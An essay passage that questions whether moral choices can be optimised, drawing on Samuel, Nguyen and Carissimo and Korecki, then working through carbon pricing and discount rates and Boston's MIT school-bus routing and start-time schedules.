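# Can moral decisions be optimised? The argument that calculation suits physical quantities but not choices that depend on context

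## What optimisation needs, and why moral choices may lack it

Optimisation means choosing, from a set of options, the one that scores highest on a stated measure. Engineers use it to size beams, and delivery firms use it to route lorries. During the Second World War, mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union began using an early form of it, linear programming, for problems ranging from wood production to the allocation of air forces. A statistician fitting a line through scattered points also optimises when she picks the slope and intercept that minimise the sum of the squared errors.

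People have long disagreed about whether optimisation can settle moral questions. If some acts are better than others, it seems that one of the acts open to a person must be the best, and that she ought to find it and do it. Critics answer that optimisation has succeeded because it has been applied to things that are measurable and predictable, which moral life mostly isn't.

### The parts of an optimisation problem

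Every optimisation problem has a set of options, an objective and, usually, some constraints. The objective is the measure to make as large or as small as possible, and its formula is called the objective function. If the objective combines several goods, each has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable option must meet, however well it scores on the objective.

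Suppose a woman has four free hours a week to divide between a food bank, which opens for only three hours, and visits to her elderly father. She decides that an hour at the food bank counts 3 and an hour with her father counts 2. If x is her hours at the food bank and y her hours with her father, her problem is to maximise 3x + 2y, with x + y at most 4, x at most 3, and neither below zero. Because the objective and the constraints are all linear, at least one corner of the permitted region has the top score, so she need only check its four corners.

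| Food bank hours, father's hours | Score with weights 3 and 2 | Score with weights 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 3, 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0, 4 | 8 | 12 |

With the first weights, she should spend three hours at the food bank and one with her father. If the weights are swapped, she should spend all four with him. The hours and the constraints are the same in both versions. A computer can solve either one instantly, but the arithmetic doesn't show which weights are right, so she has to decide that on other grounds.

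She needs only a rough idea of the weights, though, unless they are nearly equal. Any weights that favour the food bank give the answer (3, 1), whether the ratio is 3 to 2 or 10 to 1, and any that favour her father give (0, 4). If the two count equally, every permitted split that uses all four hours ties, so near that point a slight change in the weights can move three hours from one to the other.

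Two computational social scientists at ETH Zurich, Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, give the formal version. Optimisation is a process of choosing an x from a set M such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M, where f is a total order, meaning among other things that all pairs can be compared. The options therefore need a complete ordering, a ranking in which any two of them compare as better, worse or equal. This sounds like a technicality, but it comes in as soon as anyone writes down a score, because of any two different numbers one is larger. A woman who gives the food bank a 3 and her father a 2 has already claimed that the two can be compared. (Strictly, the definition demands more than a single choice does. One option has to be at least as good as each of the others, and the losers can stay unranked among themselves. A method meant for whatever options turn up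 does need the whole ordering.)

Philosophers attempted moral sums like this long before computers existed. In a 1725 book, the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson sought a "universal Canon" to compute the morality of any action. He proposed M = B × A, where M is the public good an agent produces, B is his benevolence and A is his abilities. Virtue is then B = M/A, so a tradesman who does a little good with little power can equal a prince. If self-interest helped motivate the act, its share (I) is subtracted, giving (M − I)/A; if the agent had to overcome self-interest, it is added, giving (M + I)/A. Hutcheson admitted that this might at first seem "extravagant and wild". The formula grades agents; for choosing between acts, he had a different rule, that the best action "procures the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers". Liberty Fund's *Hutcheson on Liberty and Happiness* credits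 him with coining the phrase. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, turned the idea into a procedure in a 1789 book. His calculus values each pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, its tendency to lead to more of the same kind, its freedom from the opposite kind, and the number of people it affects. It then adds the pleasures and subtracts the pains, person by person. Neither book gives a way to measure benevolence or intensity.

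### Samuel's argument

The journalist Sigal Samuel put the objection in its current form in January 2025, in Vox's *You can’t optimize your way to being a good person*. The subtitle reports that she had tried to make the perfect moral choice every time and that it "eroded my humanity". In outline the argument is this:

1. To optimise, a person needs a clear and confident answer to the question of what she is optimising for.
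2. The method suits physical features of the world that behave predictably and that call for little context and little tailoring to the individual.
3. Moral and personal choices differ on both counts. People are often unsure what they are after, and the right answer depends on who is choosing and in what situation.
4. So optimisation is the wrong method for moral and personal choices.

The first premise is too strong as stated. The woman with four free hours can be unsure of her weights and still get a definite answer. Suppose she is two-thirds confident that the weights are 3 for the food bank and 2 for her father, and one-third confident that they are the reverse. Averaging by confidence gives 8/3 for the food bank and 7/3 for her father, so the best plan is again three hours at the food bank. This is an expected value calculation, which multiplies each possible value by its probability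 and adds the results. It works only if a point on one scale is worth the same as a point on the other. A critic can fairly ask what justifies that exchange rate, but this objection is about whether the scales are comparable rather than how confident she is in the weights.

The word "physical" in the second premise matters less than it seems to. Weather is physical, yet nobody can forecast it a month ahead, and a shop's price list is predictable even though it is a social arrangement. The premise also covers only where the method does well, so the conclusion needs the further claim that it does badly everywhere else. The argument rests on context. The right answer to a context-laden choice depends on particulars of the person and the situation that a fixed list of measured features may miss. If most moral choices are like that, Samuel has a case whatever one thinks about physics.

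Here she draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who told her that producing data means stripping out context. Nguyen had explained how this happens a year earlier in *The Limits of Data*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He marks each student's essay twice, once with paragraphs of comments and once with a letter grade. The comments can respond to what the student wants to become and to months of shared discussion, but they are of almost no use to a distant law school. The grade can be used anywhere and averaged easily because it leaves all of that out. He also gives the example of the "hide", once the amount of land that would support an average family. To assess it, someone had to know the soil, the fish in the river and what happens in a drought year. Central bureaucracies preferred acres, which a stranger can measure. On this account, more data would not recover the lost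 information, because data has to mean the same thing to people who share no background, and local knowledge doesn't.

That is persuasive about institutions, but it seems weaker against the personal choices Samuel has in mind. A daughter dividing up her own week doesn't need portable data, so she can put everything she knows about her father into the weight she gives him. But that weight has to keep changing. It should go up if he is ill this week and down if he has friends staying. If she has to reset it every Sunday after thinking about how he is, the formula only records a decision she has already made.

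### Models, measures and what optimising changes

Carissimo and Korecki sort the weaknesses of optimisation into three limits. The object limit concerns the model of the world, the objective limit concerns the choice of measure, and the process limit concerns what happens to the world or the measure once somebody starts optimising. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023), from the same year, follows an optimisation from modelling through measurement and computing to use, and identifies the value judgements people make at each step, often without noticing.

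A solver works on a model, and it can produce an answer even when the model is bad. For electrons, as Carissimo and Korecki point out, theory matches experiment to as many as twelve decimal places. Social scientists who relate IQ to success in life treat a correlation above 0.5 as strong, though 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Part of the reason for the gap is that societies are open systems, always subject to influences from outside the model. Carissimo and Korecki also raise a more theoretical worry about "computationally irreducible" systems, where there is no faster way to find the state at step n than to run every step up to it. Any optimisation has to stop after some number of steps, and the behaviour that matters may come later. This rules out the claim that a solution is optimal in all circumstances, but it doesn't show that the solution is poor, so a planner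 who never expected a guarantee loses little.

Optimising magnifies the errors in a model because it favours options whose value has been overestimated. Laufer and colleagues give the example of Harry Markowitz's method for choosing an investment portfolio, which practitioners found did worse than human decisions, and worse even than splitting the money equally. The assets with the best estimated returns also tended to have the largest estimation errors, so the method put too much money into assets that had been overrated. Returns on shares are about as quantifiable as anything people care about, so Samuel's boundary around predictable quantities is, if anything, too generous to the method. The problem should be worse with moral estimates, because among a hundred ways of doing good, the one with the highest estimated benefit is likely to be one that somebody overestimated.

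Measurement also introduces proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Laufer and colleagues cite a medical algorithm meant to direct help to the patients with the greatest health needs, which its designers trained to predict future health costs. Because Black patients in the United States have had less access to care, they have cost less, and the algorithm therefore recommended fewer of them for extra resources. Nguyen gives another example, from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. In an influential report, the US State Department judged countries' efforts against sex trafficking by how many traffickers they convicted. A country that cut trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer people to convict and would appear to be failing.

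The objective limit is the one closest to ethics. Someone must choose the measure, and choosing it by optimisation requires another measure, and so on without end. The measure must also be a quantity, and Carissimo and Korecki doubt that trust, friendship and love can be quantified. With several goals and no weights, the mathematics can at most identify a Pareto front, the set of options where more of one good always means less of another. Their example is a boy at a market stall who has learned never to compare apples with oranges. He can afford ten apples, or five of each, or one apple and nine oranges. Choosing four apples and five oranges would be a mistake, since he could have had another apple, but the calculation gives him no basis for choosing among the first three options.

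They describe the boy as indifferent between the combinations on the front, which isn't quite what their argument needs. Indifference doesn't threaten optimisation, because any of the combinations would do and he could toss a coin. The threat arises if he can't rank them at all because the goods are incommensurable, meaning there is no common scale to measure them on.

It also matters whether a value enters the problem as part of the objective or as a constraint. Suppose the woman promises her father at least two hours a week and enters the promise as a constraint, keeping her weights at 3 and 2. The answer moves from (3, 1) to (2, 2), the score falls from 11 to 10, and her father gets exactly two hours. Laufer and colleagues observe that solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints. For example, a developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will build only that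 minimum. Two cities that both care about access and money may get very different transport networks if one contracts the work out to profit-maximising firms, with a clause about serving poor districts, and the other has its own agency maximise access within a budget. Moving a value into the objective isn't always safer, because a car designed only to maximise safety would never leave the garage.

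Choosing which options to include is also a judgement. The woman's problem, as formulated, doesn't include taking her father along to the food bank, so no setting of the weights will produce that answer. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a regulatory fine, which a model may reduce to one number set by a single decision-maker, though real fines result from a long process involving many people. At the computing stage, modellers often replace the problem with an easier one, or accept an answer that is only near the best, in which case someone has to decide how near is enough.

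The process limit is the least obvious. Carissimo and Korecki suggest that finding the heaviest fish in an aquarium requires lifting the fish out to weigh them, which frightens them into defecating or stress-eating and so changes their weights. Exams such as the American SAT have a similar effect on a larger scale. Once universities use the score to find the best students, students study for the test, some cheat and richer families pay for tutors, so the score starts to partly measure wealth. Optimising can also change the optimiser. Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for people taking an institution's metric as their own goal, as when academics come to want citations more than understanding. Something like this may lie behind Samuel's complaint about her humanity, and it would be a harm that the original objective did not account for.

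Laufer and colleagues end by examining the word "optimal". Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" makes the worst option the optimal one. With enough freedom over the constraints, anyone can also make a decision they have already taken optimal. If the woman has already decided on one hour at the food bank and three with her father, she need only cap the food bank at one hour, and with weights of 3 and 2 the solver will return (1, 3). Calling a decision optimal therefore doesn't justify it until one has seen the problem it solves. They don't conclude that people should give up optimisation. A defender of it could accept nearly everything in their paper and treat it as a list of repairs, such as measuring need instead of cost or adding the missing option. Such repairs fail only where the relevant particulars can't be listed in advance, which was Samuel's point about context.

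### Three questions that the argument runs together

Samuel's argument is hard to judge partly because it combines answers to three separate questions: whether a best option exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether a person should aim at it.

A best option can fail to exist even for plain numbers. There is no largest number strictly less than 3, for example, because 2.99 is larger than 2.9, 2.999 is larger still, and so on. In ethics, the usual reason to doubt that a best option exists is incommensurability. Samuel's first premise, that we are unsure what to optimise for, is about the chooser and doesn't show that there is no best option, just as a hiker who can't tell which of two peaks is higher shouldn't conclude that neither is.

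Even when a best option exists, people may be unable to find it. In chess some move is always at least as good as every other, given perfect play afterwards, but in most positions nobody can work out which. Unpredictability raises the same problem, and so does much of what Samuel says about context, because a person who doesn't know the details of a situation can't identify the best act even if there is one. A common response is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

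Even if a best option exists and is within reach, it may be a bad thing to aim at. Carissimo and Korecki borrow an example from the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, about teaching a robot to walk. If progress is measured only by how far the robot travels, falling on its face counts as an improvement, but bending its legs, which it must learn to do in order to walk, does not. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right whether or not anyone uses it to decide, from a decision procedure, which is the method a person actually follows. Bentham himself did not expect people to run his calculus before every moral judgement, and the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's reply to Samuel relies on the same distinction. Samuel's account of what constant optimising did to her is evidence about a decision procedure, but it doesn't show whether the acts she was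 looking for were the right ones.

People tend to hold one of three positions on this. Some say that a person or government should state the objective as well as it can and pick the option that scores highest, because otherwise it will make the same trade-offs without examining them. Others, including Samuel, say that moral and personal choices are the wrong kind of thing to optimise and that people should use judgement, paying attention to the particular case. A third group says that numbers should inform people's judgement, but that people can overrule the numbers.

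Nguyen holds the last of these views, although Samuel quotes him in support of hers. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he says he doesn't want to abandon data-based methods, and he concedes that trusting local experts can allow corruption, which is often why somebody asked for a number in the first place. He wants people to weigh the weaknesses of each method against those of the other. This view is attractive but the least specified of the three. It needs an account of when the judge may overrule the number, and an account precise enough to check would look much like another constraint.

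## Carbon emissions: the same tonne at different prices

In Vox, Samuel uses carbon dioxide as the example of something fit to optimise. A tonne of it has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a power station in Ohio or a taxi in Lagos, because the gas stays in the air long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere. The effect of most pollution depends on where it is released. Moving a tonne of soot from one chimney to another changes who breathes it, so a planner would have to know which chimney stands next to a school, whereas she can count tonnes of carbon dioxide without considering where they are emitted.

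### Cutting where it is cheapest

Suppose two firms each emit 100 tonnes a year, and a government wants to cut their combined emissions by 40 tonnes. Each firm makes its cheapest cuts first, so each tonne costs more to cut than the last. Once firm A has cut a tonnes, the next costs $2a, and once firm B has cut b tonnes, the next costs $6b. The total cost is therefore a² + 3b² dollars.

An even split of 20 tonnes each costs 400 + 1,200 = $1,600. A could cut one more tonne for about $40, while B is paying about $120 for its last one, so shifting one tonne of cuts from B to A saves about $80. Shifting cuts keeps saving money until the next tonne costs the same at both firms, which is the rule of equal marginal cost. Here that means 2a = 6b with a + b = 40, so A cuts 30 tonnes and B cuts 10, for 900 + 300 = $1,200, a quarter less than the even split.

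The government doesn't need to know the firms' costs. If it charges $60 for every tonne emitted, A will cut 30 tonnes and B 10, because beyond that, paying the charge is cheaper than cutting. If it doesn't know that $60 is the right charge, it can issue 160 permits and let the firms trade them until a price settles. The European Union runs such a market, and S&P Global's *Platts Energy Transition Highlights* (2026) put the price there at €86.45 a tonne on 23 October. This bears on Samuel's worry about context, because a central model would miss the particulars of each factory, but under a price the managers who know those particulars decide how much to cut.

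The same reasoning supports paying for emissions cuts abroad. An article from the Carnegie Council gives the usual case for offsets, that people can finance and achieve reductions faster where they are cheaper. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) points out that if a tonne removed cancels a tonne emitted, an average American could go on emitting more than 14 tonnes a year without guilt for about $210, or $15 a tonne. A reader may object to that even if every offset is genuine.

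The effects of any two tonnes are also the same only on average, because nobody can predict what a particular tonne will do. *The focus on emissions*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, gives the example of someone who cancels a trip. The tonne she saves might prevent a hurricane a century from now or steer one on to a worse track, and nobody will ever find out which. Climate is weather averaged over a long period and is much easier to predict, so a tonne has a reasonably well-defined expected effect, which is enough for a planner. "Predictable" in Samuel's premise therefore has to mean predictable on average, and plenty of human affairs are predictable on average too.

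### What one more tonne costs

None of this explains why the government should want 40 tonnes rather than 10 or 150, because somebody chose the target and put it into the problem as a constraint. Choosing the target by optimisation requires measuring the harm and the cost of preventing it on one scale. Economists do this with the social cost of carbon. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) defines this as the monetary value of the net harm to society from emitting one more metric ton in a given year. In principle it covers everything from lost harvests and illness to conflict and migration. The rule is then to keep cutting emissions until preventing the next tonne costs as much as the harm it would do.

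The EPA reached its number in four steps. Its analysts projected population, income and emissions as far as 2300, fed the projections into a climate model, and estimated the monetary damage from the warming by averaging the results of three separate damage functions. The damage includes deaths, so someone also had to decide how to weigh lives against income. Finally, the analysts discounted the damage back to the year of emission. They ran all four steps many times, varying whatever was uncertain. For a tonne emitted in 2020, the result was $120, $190 or $340, in 2020 dollars.

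All three figures use the same climate model and damage functions. They differ only in the discount rate, which starts at 2.5%, 2% or 1.5%. If the two firms had to pay these prices, they would cut 80 of their 200 tonnes at $120, about 127 at $190, and about 157 at $340. By $340, firm A would have stopped emitting.

### Discounting

A discount rate sets how much less a dollar counts for each year it is delayed. At 2%, $1,000 of harm in 100 years is worth 1,000/1.02¹⁰⁰, or about $138, today. At 5% it is worth about $7.60. At 7%, one of two default rates in the White House budget office's 2003 guidance, it is worth $1.15.

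Economists usually defend a rate with a formula that goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, and g, the growth rate of consumption per person, is the only term that is plainly a forecast. The term η (eta) is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and ρ (rho) is the pure rate of time preference, which discounts wellbeing itself simply because it comes later.

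Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2%. One thinks that a future person's wellbeing counts as much as anyone's now (ρ = 0) and that a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the money (η = 1), so her discount rate is 2%. The other sets ρ at 2% and η at 1.5, which gives 2 + 1.5 × 2 = 5%. Even if they agree on every fact about the climate and the economy, she will pay eighteen times as much as he will to prevent the same harm a century from now.

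Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount enjoyments because they come later. Economists who set ρ above zero answer that people prefer good things sooner. They also point out that if every future generation counts equally and there are enough of them, the present one might have to save an absurd share of its income.

The EPA tried to stay out of this argument by taking its starting rates from markets and fitting ρ and η to match. Its main evidence was what ten-year US government bonds had paid after inflation. The average was 1.55% to 1.98% from 1991 to 2020, depending on how one measures expected inflation, and 2.12% to 2.80% if the period starts in 1973. This method keeps the analysts' own preferences out of the number, but people who buy bonds are deciding what to do with their own money for ten years, and it takes a moral argument to get from that to how much they owe strangers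 in 2200. Unlike a fixed rate, the rate from the formula can turn negative in simulated futures where people get poorer, so that harm to them counts for more than the same harm today.

### Whose dollar, and which gas

If a dollar matters less to a richer person a century from now, it should also matter less to a richer person today. Equity weights apply this idea by counting a dollar lost by a poor person as more than a dollar lost by a rich one. Suppose a flood takes $100 each from a farmer who lives on $2,000 a year and an accountant who lives on $40,000. Without weights, the two losses count the same. With η, which sets how quickly a dollar matters less as income rises, at 1, the farmer's loss counts as $2,000 and the accountant's as $100. With η at 1.5, the farmer's loss counts as about $8,900.

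According to the EPA, a US government working group used only studies without equity weights for its first estimates in 2009. That choice wasn't neutral, because the social cost adds up what people would pay to avoid the damage, and poor people can't pay much. A decent argument against the weights is that once the farmer's $100 loss counts as $2,000, a scheme that spends $1,500 to prevent it passes the test, although he would much rather have the $1,500.

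A planner who wants one budget for all greenhouse gases also has to convert them into carbon dioxide equivalents. Methane traps far more heat per tonne, but most of it leaves the air within a couple of decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. The conversion rate therefore depends on the time horizon. Over 20 years a tonne of methane traps as much heat as roughly 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and over 100 years as much as roughly 30. A planner who can cut either one tonne of methane or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide will cut the methane if they use the 20-year horizon and the carbon dioxide if they use the 100-year one. Measurement cannot determine which horizon to use. Pricing the damage from each gas directly avoids the choice of horizon, but the planner must again choose a discount rate. In the EPA's figures for 2020, a tonne of methane does as much harm as about 11 tonnes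 of carbon dioxide at a discount rate of 2.5%, and about 7 at 1.5%.

### The American figure

US administrations' estimates of the social cost of carbon have differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The figures below, from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), are for a tonne emitted in 2030, except in the 2019 row. They are only roughly comparable because their methods and dollar years differ.

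| Estimate | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group, 2010 (Obama) | 50 (2007 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| EPA, 2019 (Trump) | 1 to 8 (2016 dollars) | 7% to 3% | United States only |
| Working group, 2021 (Biden) | 89 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| EPA, 2023 (Biden) | 140 to 380 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% to 1.5% | Worldwide |

The fall under the first Trump administration came from counting only harm inside the United States and using higher discount rates, not from any new finding about the climate. According to the EPA, the rest of the method stayed the same.

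The 2023 rise had more mixed causes. In slides for Vermont's climate council, the EPA (2024) compared its central figure of $190 for 2020 emissions with the working group's $51. Better science explains some of the increase, since the figure for 2030 emissions rose from $89 to $140 even with a discount rate of 2.5% in both cases. Lowering the starting rate to 2% raises it further, to $230, so the lower discount rate contributed at least as much as the new climate and damage models.

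Since 2025 the federal government has had no standard figure. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group by executive order and withdrew its estimates. In May, Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued the official guidance, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*. He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as their statutes plainly require, and not to put a dollar value on emissions even where case law makes them count the tonnes. He expected the exceptions to be "few to none". Nothing appears to have replaced that guidance by October 2026.

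Clark's reason is that the uncertainties are too great, including which discount rate to use. This is close to Samuel's first premise, that one shouldn't optimise without a clear and confident measure. Clark has a point, since a figure that nearly triples depending on the discount rate is less certain than it looks in a spreadsheet. But agencies still add up everything else, and a total that includes the cost of a regulation but leaves out the climate in effect prices the harm at zero. A federal appeals court sent back a fuel-economy rule in 2008 because the value of cutting emissions, whatever it was, was "certainly not zero".

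In February 2026 the EPA ended greenhouse-gas standards for cars and trucks (Federal Register, 2026), and officials claimed this would save over $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026) reported in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* that this sum leaves out every benefit of the standards, and that by one of the agency's own calculations the repeal could cost billions. Officials gave the emissions no weight in the figure they presented to the public, though people who prefer judgement to calculation might have hoped that officials without a carbon price would weigh them in some other way.

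The earlier estimates also counted some damage as zero. The EPA conceded that its 2023 figures omit most damage from extreme weather and tipping points, and so are probably too low. A scientific review, covered in Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* (October 2026), found that the damage could be up to four times higher than earlier estimates. More research can narrow that gap, but it can't settle how much weight to give people living in 2126.

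### Subsistence and luxury

Even if everyone agreed on $190, it wouldn't follow that every tonne should cost its emitter $190. In a 1993 article, "Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions", the philosopher Henry Shue criticised the rule of cutting emissions wherever it is cheapest. The cheapest tonne to cut may be one that somebody needs to emit to live. Poor farmers release methane when they flood paddies to grow rice, and ranchers release it by raising cattle for people who could easily eat something else. Ranking these emissions only by cost per tonne ignores what they are for. It may require the farmer to give up a necessity so that someone else can keep a luxury, which Shue considers unfair however much money it saves.

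Under a flat carbon price of $190 a tonne, a family that lives on $1,000 a year and emits one tonne by cooking must pay 19% of its income or stop cooking. A banker who earns $200,000 and emits one tonne on a weekend flight pays about 0.1% of her income and still flies. The family's tonne counts as the cheaper one to cut because people's response to a price depends on what they can pay as well as what they need.

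Shue suggested keeping the market but giving people in poor regions an emissions allowance that nobody could buy from them. Emissions above that allowance could still be traded. This adds a constraint to the optimisation and leaves the rest unchanged.

Economists mostly reply that the family's problem is its low income, which a government should address directly by charging everyone the same carbon price and returning the money. Suppose the banker emits 20 tonnes a year and the family emits one. At $190 a tonne, they pay $3,990 in total. If each household gets half of that back, the family receives $1,995 after paying $190, so it can afford to keep cooking as before. But if a cleaner stove would eliminate its tonne of emissions for $60, the family would save money by switching. Exempting it from the charge would remove that incentive.

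Exemptions also require an official to decide which tonnes are luxuries. A flight may be a holiday or a last chance to see a dying parent, and the passenger knows which. *Universalizability Done Right*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests balancing the average social cost of a unit of carbon against the benefit people get from the energy. Only the cost has to be the same for everyone. A carbon price lets people judge the benefit using what they know about their own lives, which counts against the view that a single number must ignore context.

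Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who held Clark's post under President Obama, makes a similar argument in his book *Climate Justice*. According to Eco-Business' *The ethics of carbon pricing*, he wants the United States to set a price that reflects the net cost to everyone emissions affect, now or later. He adds that justice requires rich countries to compensate poor ones for the damage.

This is a good reply if somebody makes the transfers. A government that taxes carbon can compensate its own citizens, but no authority can make one country compensate another's, and without the transfer the family goes without its fuel. Shue was writing about an international treaty, so he couldn't assume the transfers would be made. His protected allowance looks safer unless payments are reliable, in which case one price probably does more for the poor than exemptions would.

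Samuel could accept all this and say that she meant only the easy part, finding the cheapest 40 tonnes to cut. A government can do that because tonnes are interchangeable. But choosing 40 as the target depends on ρ, η and whose losses count, and people are at least as unsure of those as the woman dividing her week was of her weights. If that doubt rules out optimising moral choices, it also rules out most of carbon policy. Otherwise, the case against optimising moral choices has to rest on context.

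## Boston's school buses and school start times

In 2017, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) solved two optimisation problems for Boston's public schools. The first was how to route the school buses, and the district began using the new routes that autumn. The second was when each school should start and end its day. The district published the team's schedule in December and dropped it fifteen days later, after parents carrying signs such as "Families over algorithms" had packed a public meeting.

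The same people used similar mathematics on the same city, so the two projects come close to a controlled comparison. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman quotes an opponent who said that algorithms can help a shipping company move packages but are less useful for moving children, a view Samuel would presumably share. But the district kept the new bus routes, which also move children.

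### Routing the buses

Boston families choose from a list of about ten schools, so one school may draw pupils from more than twenty zip codes. According to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*, the district spent around $2,000 per pupil a year on transport, more than any other district in the country. Ten staff members needed about 3,000 hours to draw the routes by hand. In April 2017 the district opened a competition to improve on them, and the MIT professor Dimitris Bertsimas won it with two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

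Their main objective was to use as few buses as possible. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, break the problem into four steps, starting with assigning pupils to stops. Each pupil has a list of permitted stops within walking distance, which can leave out any that would mean crossing a main road. About 5,000 pupils with special needs have only one permitted stop, their own front door. For each school, the program then minimises

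number of stops + λ × total walking distance

where λ (lambda) is a weight. Suppose that closing a stop would make five pupils walk 100 metres further each. The program closes it if 500λ is less than 1, so it will close the stop if λ is 0.001 and keep it if λ is 0.003. Even here, somebody has to decide how much a child's walk matters.

The second step joins the stops into trips. The program builds many possible trips, adding one stop at a time with some randomness, and keeps only those where all the pupils fit on the bus and no child rides for more than an hour. It then looks for the smallest set of trips that reaches every stop, giving some weight to the time pupils spend riding. The plan also has to meet many specific requirements. Some pupils need a wheelchair lift, some need the same driver every year, and some can't share a bus because they have been in fights.

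The best plan for one school can be bad for the district. Suppose a school can use ten long trips or eleven short ones. If the short trips finish early enough for the buses to go on to a second school, the district may need fewer buses overall with eleven, even though ten looks better for the first school alone. The third step therefore takes several plans for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides, and picks the combination that lets the district reuse buses the most. In the team's tests, choosing between two plans per school this way did 20% better than giving each school its own best plan. The last step works out an itinerary for every bus.

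The program treats driving times as known, but they vary with traffic. To allow for this, the team scheduled buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before the bell, though unloading may take only three minutes.

The program found routes that served everyone with 530 buses, 18% fewer than the 650 needed for the hand-drawn routes. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year so that the change would go smoothly. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later account by the team and school officials, gives the cut as 7%, while Route Fifty gives 8%. Fifty out of 650 is 7.7%, so they probably rounded differently. The district saved close to $5 million a year, or about $100,000 a bus, and the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. Staff kept adjusting the routes by hand. Two years later the education news site The 74 put the fleet at around 620, so some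 of the reduction may not have lasted.

### How start times affect the number of buses

Suppose three schools each need ten busloads of pupils. If they all open at 8:30, the district needs thirty buses. If they open at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, ten buses can serve all three in turn.

Suppose the high school has the 7:30 slot and the district moves it to 8:30 so that teenagers can sleep. The high school would then start at the same time as a primary school, and the district would need twenty buses instead of ten. At $100,000 each, the extra ten would cost $1 million a year. The district can avoid that cost by moving the primary school to 7:30, but then the younger children have to get up earlier.

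Before the MIT project, officials could not reliably predict such effects. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* reports that when Boston changed one school's start time in 2016, costs unexpectedly rose by more than $1 million.

### Choosing a schedule

In 2017, 74% of Boston's high-school pupils started before 8:00, although research links early starts to lost sleep, worse grades and depression in teenagers. A third of primary pupils finished after 4:00, and some had to walk home in the dark. Most of the times dated from 1990. A policy from that year required schools to rotate through three start times every five years, but the district never enforced it. By 2017, primary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later.

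After consulting the public about its broad values, the district settled on four aims. It wanted more high-school pupils to start after 8:00, fewer primary pupils to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and transport savings that it could spend in classrooms. It also wanted to pursue all four fairly.

The model scores a schedule using two kinds of penalty. The first measures how bad a given time is for a given school. The second applies to each pair of schools and is low if a bus can easily serve one after the other. The program adds these up, with a weight for each aim, and looks for the lowest total. There are far too many schedules to check them all, so it starts with one, changes the times of a few schools while holding the rest fixed, keeps any improvement, and repeats until no such change helps. A better schedule may still exist, but reaching it would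 mean changing the times of more schools at once.

The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs and officials compared the resulting schedules, so nobody had to decide first how much weight to give each goal. Best Practice AI's case study *Boston Public Schools's plan to reconfigure start times for high school students* reproduces three of the schedules from a 2018 Boston Globe article.

| Schedule | Buses | Parents satisfied | High-school pupils with later starts | Effect on the yearly budget |
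|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 455 | 37% | 56% | saves at least $14.5 million |
| All high schools after 8:00, more parents satisfied | 935 | 56% | 100% | costs at least $33.5 million |
| The officials' choice | 480 | 40% | 94% | saves at least $12 million |

The schedule the officials chose needs 25 more buses than the cheapest one and gives another 38% of high-school pupils a later start, which seems good value for $2.5 million. Satisfying parents is much harder, because those at the same school want different start times, and nearly half would be unhappy even with 935 buses.

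According to the later account, the chosen schedule would have cut the share of high-school pupils starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of primary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. It would also have saved $12 million a year on top of the routing savings. Bertsimas and his students put the figure at up to $18 million, perhaps because they counted from the original 650 buses.

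The plan's effect on fairness is less clear. According to Goodman, about 54% of pupils in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the hour parents liked best. Under the old times, the highest share in any group was 39%, among white pupils. But those figures cover pupils of all ages. For primary schools alone, GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reports that 10% of white pupils, 27% of Latino pupils and 31% of black pupils started before 8:00. Under the new schedule, just under half of every group would have done so. The plan would thus have closed the gap between the groups by starting more young children in every group before 8:00.

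### The vote and the protests

On 6 December 2017, the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for a policy setting out the aims that future schedules should optimise. Families learned their schools' new start times the following evening. About 85% of schools would start at a different time, with a median change of one hour. Seventeen would open at least two hours earlier, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017).

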